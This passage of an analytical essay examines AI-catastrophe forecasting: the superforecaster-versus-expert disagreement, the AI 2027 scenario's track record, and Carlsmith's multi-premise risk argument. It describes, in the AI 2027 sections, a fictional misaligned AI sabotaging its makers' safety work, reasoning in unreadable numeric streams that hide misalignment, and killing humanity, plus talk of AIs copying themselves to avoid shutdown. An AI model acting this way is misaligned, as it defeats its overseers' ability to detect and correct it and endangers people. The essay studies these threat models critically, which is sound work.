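Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was about the tournament's superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five named AI safety researchers. If three of those researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that convincing new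 evidence had appeared.

These conditional estimates were unstable. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37 percent if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When the researchers asked participants to think about the same disasters for an hour, the median was 17 percent, so the disasters went from raising the estimated risk to lowering it. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would change their estimates very little, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because political interest in regulation was growing.

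Unclear wording added to the difficulty. A LessWrong commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure whether avoiding shutdown meant restarting copies elsewhere or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. If a skeptic pictured the easier version and an opponent the harder one, they could give different answers without disagreeing about any actual event.

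Even if AI solved a famous mathematical problem, neither group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have changed much. One of the ten-minute questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The median skeptic gave this a 20 percent chance and the median concerned participant 10 percent. The skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12 percent if AI solved such a problem and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20 percent if it did and about 24 percent if it didn't.

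### Expectations about change as covering laws

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to beliefs that go beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, that technology takes a long time to spread, and that people respond to dangers as they emerge. The concerned participants noted that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived, and inferred that the arrival of a more intelligent species is often fatal to less intelligent ones. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the skeptics did.

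Both generalizations work much like covering laws. Like "states combine against any state that grows too strong", each supplies a default outcome, and anyone who expects something else has to explain why. The disagreement also resembled the pattern in Tetlock and Lebow's surveys, where experts' theories were more closely related to what they thought would follow from a change than to whether they thought the change could have happened. Here the two groups almost agreed about how likely the change was. Asked whether AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, the median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent.

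They disagreed about the consequences. Skeptics argued that killing everyone would remain very difficult, and that AI would need physical abilities that lag behind its cognitive ones. Some thought civilization might collapse and then recover, which resembles a second-order counterfactual about the future. People on the same side also sometimes interpreted the same event differently. When the researchers asked about a year of world economic growth above 15 percent by 2070, ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe and eight said it would lower it. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, while others saw it as a sign that people had kept powerful AI under control.

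A concerned participant called Teshi noticed another difference. Skeptics listed the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must all go right for it to survive. Multiplying the probabilities in each list can give very different estimates. Suppose catastrophe requires five steps, each 40 percent likely given the ones before. Its probability is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 percent. If survival instead requires five steps, each similarly 80 percent likely, the probability of survival is about 33 percent and that of catastrophe is about 67 percent.

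Both multiplications are correct, but the skeptic's chain omits other routes to catastrophe, and the concerned participant's chain may include steps that aren't necessary for humanity's survival. If one person wrote out both chains, the probabilities of catastrophe and survival would add up to 34 percent instead of 100, which would at least show that something was missing.

If the skeptics' law is mainly about speed, they should still expect danger, but later. Their answers about a longer period fit this. The researchers asked about six bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance that at least one would happen in the next thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30 percent.

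| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The agreement may be partly due to the list, since naming several kinds of disaster tends to raise the total probability people assign to them. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40 percent, compared with the 30 percent they gave for the whole millennium. Medians don't have to add up, so the skeptics weren't necessarily inconsistent, but the gap is a reason to treat the 30 percent as approximate. The groups still disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

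The comparison with covering laws has serious limits. Historians who reject a close call already know what happened and may be protecting an explanation of it. Nobody knows how AI will turn out, so neither hindsight bias nor a failed prediction about 2100 can explain the gap between the two sides.

The researchers chose the groups for their disagreement about AI risk. Tetlock and Lebow measured experts' theories separately, but the institute inferred worldviews afterward, largely from comments participants had made while defending their estimates. The two groups also differed in profession and social circle, and with 11 people in each, there is no way to tell which difference mattered.

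A survey closer to the older ones would ask a broad sample how quickly past technologies changed society, then ask the same people about AI some months later. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, offers a useful way to sort the answers. It divides arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, moral and causal premises, the last of which are connecting principles.

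### Who underestimated AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

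| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so they are closer to a single surprise, and the true ratio is probably closer to that for one result than to 65 to 1.

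The scores on green technology make it doubtful that the experts simply had better judgment. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

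This record gives mixed support to the skeptics' rule that the world changes slowly. Individual forecasters couldn't beat a formula that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The rule works well across most subjects, but it worked badly for AI benchmarks. It might still hold for how fast AI spreads through the economy, which benchmarks don't measure.

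The superforecasters' estimates of extinction are not necessarily too low by a similar factor. A hypothetical skeptic might give fast progress a 10 percent chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5 percent if progress is fast and about 0.06 percent if it is slow, which makes the overall risk about 0.1 percent. After learning that progress is fast, the skeptic should raise that estimate to 0.5 percent. This fivefold increase closes very little of the gap to 20 percent, because most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do.

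The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Because only a small share of the scored questions were about AI, this mainly means that general forecasting skill wasn't associated with any particular view of the risk. Accuracy on AI questions might be more informative, but four closely related results are too few to measure it.

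Newer work tracks forecasts instead of arranging debates. The institute's recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), published its fifth round on 23 February 2026. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment disputed the institute's summary, which had called superforecasters "bullish" about AI overtaking them at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the answer.

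The 2023 debate included a similar question: whether AI would beat a team of ten superforecasters by 2030. The median probability was 33 percent among concerned participants and 19 percent among skeptics. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that the very best human forecasters were still ahead of AI, but predicted that AI would catch up within about six months.

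In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers also pointed out a mistake. The institute had presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panelists would say that the rapid scenario was the best match. An expert who is sure progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording.

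### Whether the participants should have moved

The estimates barely changed, which could mean that both groups were defending a worldview. After eighty hours of reading and argument, the median skeptic's estimate had moved by 0.02 percentage points, and each side mostly trusted authorities who already agreed with it. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of motivated reasoning.

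The small shifts could also mean that there was little to learn. The concerned participants worked on AI or knew it well, and the skeptics had already forecast the risk of extinction from AI in the tournament. By the end, each side could summarize the other's case accurately. Someone who has already considered an argument shouldn't change their mind on hearing it again, and consistency with a prior theory isn't in itself a bias. Small shifts are also common when scholars collaborate with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

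The second reading fits the arguments better than the disagreement itself. Learning that 11 thoughtful people have studied the same case and reached a very different number is also evidence. A concerned participant at 25 percent who gave equal weight to a skeptic's 0.1 percent would move to about 12.5 percent by averaging the probabilities, or to about 2 percent by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The concerned group's median fell only to 20 percent. Each side must therefore have thought its own judgment more reliable on this subject.

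Each side had a reason to doubt the other's estimate. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on political questions that resolved within two years, and AI safety researchers rely on theories that nobody has been able to test. But these reasons give neither side much ground for confidence in its own estimate.

The concerned participants who responded to political news moved toward their opponents, which is some evidence against pure stubbornness. To test this properly, researchers could adapt Tetlock's experiments with invented documents. They would give both groups the same description of a new METR study, vary only whether the AI model managed to copy itself, and ask how sound the methods were. They could then compare each person's new estimate with the one that person had given in advance for that result. It would be hard to defend a skeptic who had said an alarming finding would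 move them from 0.1 to 1 percent, but who then stayed at 0.1 and criticized the methods. The same would be true of a concerned participant who ignored a reassuring finding.

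## The AI 2027 scenario as evidence

The 2023 debate was about what AI might do to civilization over decades, while the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes one route to catastrophe month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

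The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By early 2026 its AI agents help it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than its staff alone could, and a few months later China starts merging its AI research into one national project. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain builds an AI that codes better than its best engineers, and by September it has one that does AI research better than any human. This model is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and in October somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

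AI 2027 has two endings. In the one the authors found more plausible, the committee lets development continue at full speed. AI far better than humans at every mental task arrives in December 2027, governments come to depend on it, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control.

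The website also contains forecasts of computing power, AI goals, security, and how soon and how fast AI will overtake humans. The story is only partly based on them. Lifland explained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team worked out most of the computing figures early and put them straight into the story. The team did much of the work on timing later, when moving the events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so the timing forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning. Their agreement with the story's dates is therefore not independent support for those dates.

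AI 2027 is specific because vague claims about the future are hard to check, and because writing out every stage made its writers notice questions they had missed. Another reason, Lifland said in the interview, is that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. That may be true, but feeling more real doesn't make a scenario more likely.

### How the dated claims have fared

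The title made the date look firmer than the authors intended. In April 2025 they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to overtake top human experts, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median. For example, a forecaster might give 2026 a 10 percent chance, 2027 20 percent, 2028 15 percent and 2029 10 percent, and spread the other 45 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed. Several newspapers still wrote as if the authors had been confident about 2027 and then backed down. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* set out to correct that account.

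In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive claims were on schedule. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, the team had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

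The 65 percent figure depends on how one weights the claims. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the team averaged by category so that these wouldn't dominate. Counting every claim equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The team's choice lowered its own score, so it was hardly self-serving. The descriptive claims are a weaker test. The team conceded that some were already true when it published them, and a reader pointed out that it had never said how often models had to change to count as "frequently" updated.

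Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August 2026, events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. The scenario had predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which apparently hadn't happened. It had also overestimated how important the public would consider AI, and the team wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure this. They probably wouldn't have questioned the survey if it had matched their prediction, but they did list the result as their biggest error.

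In November the comparison changed again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup had been less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

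METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall factor from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI's share is the same, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The scenario reaches roughly that level in early 2026, because algorithms are improving 50 percent faster and account for about half of all progress. Reality would then be some months behind the scenario. The central estimate is still the best single guess, and it favors the scenario.

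The authors have changed their forecasts a lot in both directions. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the team's forecasters thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress from the start, says the authors moved gradually toward its position in 2025 and then abruptly back.

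This record compares well with that of the hedgehogs in Tetlock's book, who revised their views only about a fifth as much as they should have after a surprise. The authors moved their forecasts later after a slow year and earlier after a fast one. Other people moved theirs in November too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, though many skeptics remain. Many of those who moved were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had found separate evidence.

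The November forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. The team stated this condition clearly only in August 2026. Before that, some members had assumed it and others hadn't. The condition is reasonable, but the team is also trying to bring about a slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. If companies or governments agree, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast for 2027 was right.

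### The probability of one path

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who read part of the scenario in draft, calls it "undeniably vivid" in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* and compares its flourishes to a thriller. He cites a passage in which the President, who is used to flattery and betrayal, worries that the AIs may be planning the same. The forecast doesn't depend on the President's mood, but such a passage may make the events around it easier to believe.

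The causal links are a more serious worry than the flourishes. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters rated a break in US-Soviet relations as more likely when the question gave an invasion of Poland as the cause. *AI 2027* gives a cause for almost every event. The theft explains why the race tightens, and the tight race explains why the committee carries on. Each event leads the reader to expect the next, so the ending can seem likely even though every added event makes the full story less likely.

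To see how much less, divide the story into eight steps:

1. AI substantially speeds up AI research by early 2026.
2. China merges its AI research into one project.
3. China steals a leading American model.
4. A company fully automates coding in 2027.
5. AI far better than humans at everything follows within a year.
6. That AI is working against its makers.
7. Officials see warning signs and carry on.
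8. The AI kills almost everyone by 2030.

Suppose a reader gives each of the eight steps an 80 percent chance if all the earlier ones have happened. AI 2027 gives no such figures, so this number is only an illustration. The chance of the whole path is then 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent. A reader who finds every step quite convincing should still put the odds at about five to one against the story happening as written.

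The authors don't dispute this. Their introduction calls the story "one of many possible futures", and Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. For example, they had to choose particular goals for the AI, and Lifland recalled giving their choice perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. Changing step 6 from 80 percent to 15 would cut the path's probability to about 3 percent. But an AI with other goals might also turn on its makers, so the risk of a takeover wouldn't fall by the same proportion.

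Lifland also explained why the team didn't just write down the most likely event for each month. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, the most likely outcome that month is that nothing extraordinary happens. But over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. A story made up of only the most likely events would therefore probably be less eventful than the real future. A realistic story has to include some unlikely events, even though each one it names probably won't happen.

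Other paths can lead to the same general outcome. In the example, 83 percent of possible futures depart from the story somewhere. If a quarter of those also end in an AI takeover, the total probability of a takeover is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.25, or about 38 percent. If only 2 percent do, the total is about 18 percent. The probability of one path is therefore a minimum for the probability of the outcome, which could be slightly or much higher.

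Events have already illustrated the difference. As far as the authors could tell in August 2026, step 2 hadn't happened on time, so the exact path had failed. Three months later, they thought superhuman AI researchers were more likely to arrive in 2027 than they had previously thought. These judgments are consistent because AI research in America can speed up regardless of what China does.

But if a failed prediction about China hardly counts against the outcome, as the authors reply, a successful one would hardly have counted in its favor. The same goes for much of the scenario's record so far. The authors describe the part up to the end of 2026 as better grounded than the rest, because they could extend existing trends. Good predictions about revenue and coding are evidence about how fast AI is improving, but only weak evidence about whether AI will turn on its makers.

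The team's role-playing exercises are better support for the claim that different paths lead to similar outcomes. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, it has run more than 30. They start from the scenario's April 2027, the last point that feels to the authors "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most end with AI far beyond human ability, which only sometimes follows human intentions, and a few include a world war. But every game starts with a coding AI that already outperforms humans and a stolen copy of it in China. The results are therefore better evidence of what the participants think would follow from that situation than of how likely it is to arise.

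### When multiplying gives too low an answer

Breaking a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities can also produce a figure that is far too small. The best-known case in this field is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the case for worrying about AI into six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

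| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
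| Humanity as a whole permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Critics say that this method invites the "multiple stage fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for reaching a low probability by listing many stages and giving each a cautious figure. This happens partly because people hesitate to write numbers close to 100 percent. If the right figure for each of six steps is 95 percent, the right figure for the conclusion is 74 percent. A cautious judge who gives each step 80 percent gets 26 percent, and one who first splits every step in two and gives each half 80 percent gets 7 percent. A skeptic could make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing the argument into enough steps, without appearing unreasonable about any one of them.

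People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three bad events has a 90 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Each event has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The correct chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5 percent, because the first bad event is a strong sign that AI is hard to control, which makes the others much more likely. Carlsmith's figures were meant to be conditional in this way, but nobody can check whether a person has really imagined a world in which the first four premises are true.

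The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave much higher figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. His version has three premises, with probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen even if not all three premises were true.

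The number of steps accounts for only some of the gap between 5 and 77 percent. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's six figures is about 61 percent, and that of Soares's three is about 92 percent. At those averages, three steps would give Carlsmith 23 percent, and six would give Soares 59 percent, so most of the gap remains when both arguments have the same number of steps. Soares also took the gap as a sign that he and Carlsmith disagreed about the facts.

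The fallacy also doesn't justify assigning 95 percent to every step. Some chains really are unlikely, and 40 percent may be the right probability for one of Carlsmith's premises. A better check, suggested by the 2023 debate, is to multiply the probabilities of the steps to a good outcome as well and see how far the sum of the two results falls short of 100 percent.

### What the experiments suggest about readers

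Most of the detail in *AI 2027* consists of events that must all happen for the scenario to come true, whereas Tetlock and Lebow listed alternative ways the missile crisis could have ended violently. The scenario's two endings are also alternatives, but they cover only futures in which AI surpasses humans within about three years, much as Tetlock and Lebow's list left out peaceful endings. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) summarizes the prediction as either utopia or total annihilation by 2030. A reader who comes away with those two possibilities may forget that AI progress could be slower or that governments could stop it.

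The website also contains material outside the story, such as explanations of why the authors expect coding to be automated early. This material can give readers good reason to raise their estimate of how likely a step is. So an increase after reading isn't in itself a sign of bias; that depends on whether the reader could point to a reason they hadn't known before. More detail also doesn't always persuade. The missile-crisis specialists who considered twelve what-ifs were no less certain of peace than those who considered three.

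Lifland's remark that scenarios feel more real is an author's impression of readers. To measure the effect, researchers could give some people the scenario, others the same reasons without the story, and others an equally vivid story about slow progress, then ask everyone for the probability of the same outcomes. If the two stories shifted readers' estimates in opposite directions, and by more than the reasons alone did, the extra shift would be due to vividness.

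Inflated estimates of the probability of an AI takeover can't be defended as an offset to hindsight bias, so AI 2027 is closer to Tetlock's exercise on the futures of Canada and Japan, which made experts' forecasts worse. Hindsight bias can still affect how people grade the scenario. In late 2026 it's easy to feel that everyone knew coding agents would take off, and so to give AI 2027 too little credit. The best protection is to compare its claims with other people's written predictions from the same time.

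Readers' theories probably affect which steps they find weak. FutureSearch's forecasters expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. Someone who believes technology always spreads slowly will doubt the one-year jump from automated coding to AI that surpasses everyone at everything, while someone who thinks governments are competent will doubt the theft or the committee's vote. These may be good objections, but a general view about how technology spreads is relevant to the pace of AI and much less relevant to whether spies could copy a file from a data center.

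The two endings make a test possible because the story is the same until October 2027. Researchers could show all readers the shared part, followed by the disaster for half of them and the rescue for the other half, then ask everyone how likely the theft in February was. The ending gives no information about the theft's likelihood. If people who dislike the idea of AI risk found the theft less believable only when it led to disaster, they would be adjusting their estimates to protect their view of AI risk, and so would worried readers who found it *more* believable in that version.

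### What a scenario can be used for

A scenario is most useful for answering someone who says that an outcome is impossible or that nobody can explain how it would happen. More detail helps here, because every added date or budget is another place where the story could contradict itself. AI 2027 was written period by period, scrapped, and then written again the same way. But a lack of contradictions shows only that the outcome's probability is above zero. One could write an equally coherent story in which AI progress stalls in 2027 for lack of electricity.

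Writing a scenario can also reveal that a plan lacks a step. The AI 2027 team tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment (giving AI the intended goals) within two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that they couldn't make one realistic, because it needed geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe. Anyone who expects a longer slowdown to keep AI safe now has to explain how the United States and China would agree to one.

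That is a useful discovery, but the difficulty of writing an ending is a poor measure of how unlikely it is. The students who struggled to list ten ways the war in Nepal could have gone differently seem to have taken that difficulty as a sign that other outcomes were unlikely. The authors may also have found good endings hard to write because they share a theory of how governments behave. Writers with more experience of arms control might have found it easier.

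Another important step in the story comes in March 2027, when OpenBrain's models begin to reason in streams of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. According to the notes to AI 2027, if AI is still reasoning mostly in honest, readable English when it automates research, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story should be "importantly different and more optimistic". So a reader can learn from the notes what to watch for without deciding how likely the whole story is.

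A scenario is less suited to estimating probability than to its other uses, at least when it is published, but it becomes more useful for this as its dates pass. The AI 2027 team adjusts its forecasts by checking whether events are roughly on track and then estimating how fast they are moving compared with the story. This works for quantities that change at a measurable rate, such as revenue, but not for events such as a theft or a committee's vote, which can't happen at 75 percent of the predicted pace. The method could also turn into the "off-on-timing" defense of failed forecasts, because the team could keep slowing the story down and never have to call it wrong. To prevent this, the team could say in advance what pace, or which missed events, would make them abandon the story instead of stretching its timeline.

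### How to read one

A reader who wants to estimate a probability should choose the outcome and date before reading the scenario, and write down a probability for every possibility. For example, a hypothetical reader in April 2025 might consider the end of 2030.

| By the end of 2030 | Before reading | After *AI 2027* | After rival stories | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has taken control from humans | 10% | 25% | 25% | 14% |
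| No takeover, but AI far surpasses humans | 20% | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Neither, because people deliberately slowed AI down | 20% | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Neither, for any other reason | 50% | 50% | 55% | 36% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 135% | 100% |

After reading the scenario, the reader raises the estimates for both of its endings but forgets to lower any others. The next step is to give the other outcomes stories of equal length and quality, preferably from people who believe them. Lunt, for example, wrote a rival forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, after deciding that the scenario was "way off". *AI 2027* offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few it inspired, so readers may have to write some of their own. In the example, adding these stories raises the total of the reader's estimates to 135 percent.

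The reader could now divide every probability by 1.35, which would make a takeover and a future with safe, superhuman AI equally likely, at 18.5 percent each. Before reading, the reader had thought the takeover half as likely as the safe future. Scaling the probabilities would preserve this change in their ratio, even if the change came only from the vividness of the first ending.

A better method is to return to the original figures and change them only for new reasons. Suppose the reader had never considered that AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement. That idea makes superhuman AI by 2030 more likely, but isn't in itself evidence about who would control the AI. The reader therefore takes 12 points from the last row and divides them between the first two in their original ratio of one to two, raising those rows to 14 and 28 percent. A rival story about a treaty contained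 one good argument, so the third row gains 2 points, also from the last.

The eight steps can then serve as a check. If the reader still gives each step an 80 percent chance, the exact path has a 17 percent chance, which can't be right if a takeover by *any* route has only the 14 percent chance the reader just gave it. Perhaps 80 percent is too high for an event as specific as the theft, or perhaps 14 percent is too low. The arithmetic doesn't show which estimate is wrong, but it gives the reader a reason to re-examine particular steps.

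For those steps, it helps to ask people who had no part in writing the story. In a pilot study described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters answered such questions. One question was how likely progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. That is close to the jump between steps 4 and 5, and the participants could judge it without reading the scenario's two-year story about OpenBrain.

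The division into four rows is also a choice, and people tend to spread their estimates too evenly across whatever list they see. Readers can check for this by repeating the exercise with a different division, for example by first judging whether AI will far surpass humans by 2030 and only then who would be in control. If a takeover gets 14 percent one way and 30 percent the other, their estimate is a range, and they have reason to be wary of any decision that depends on where in that range the truth lies.
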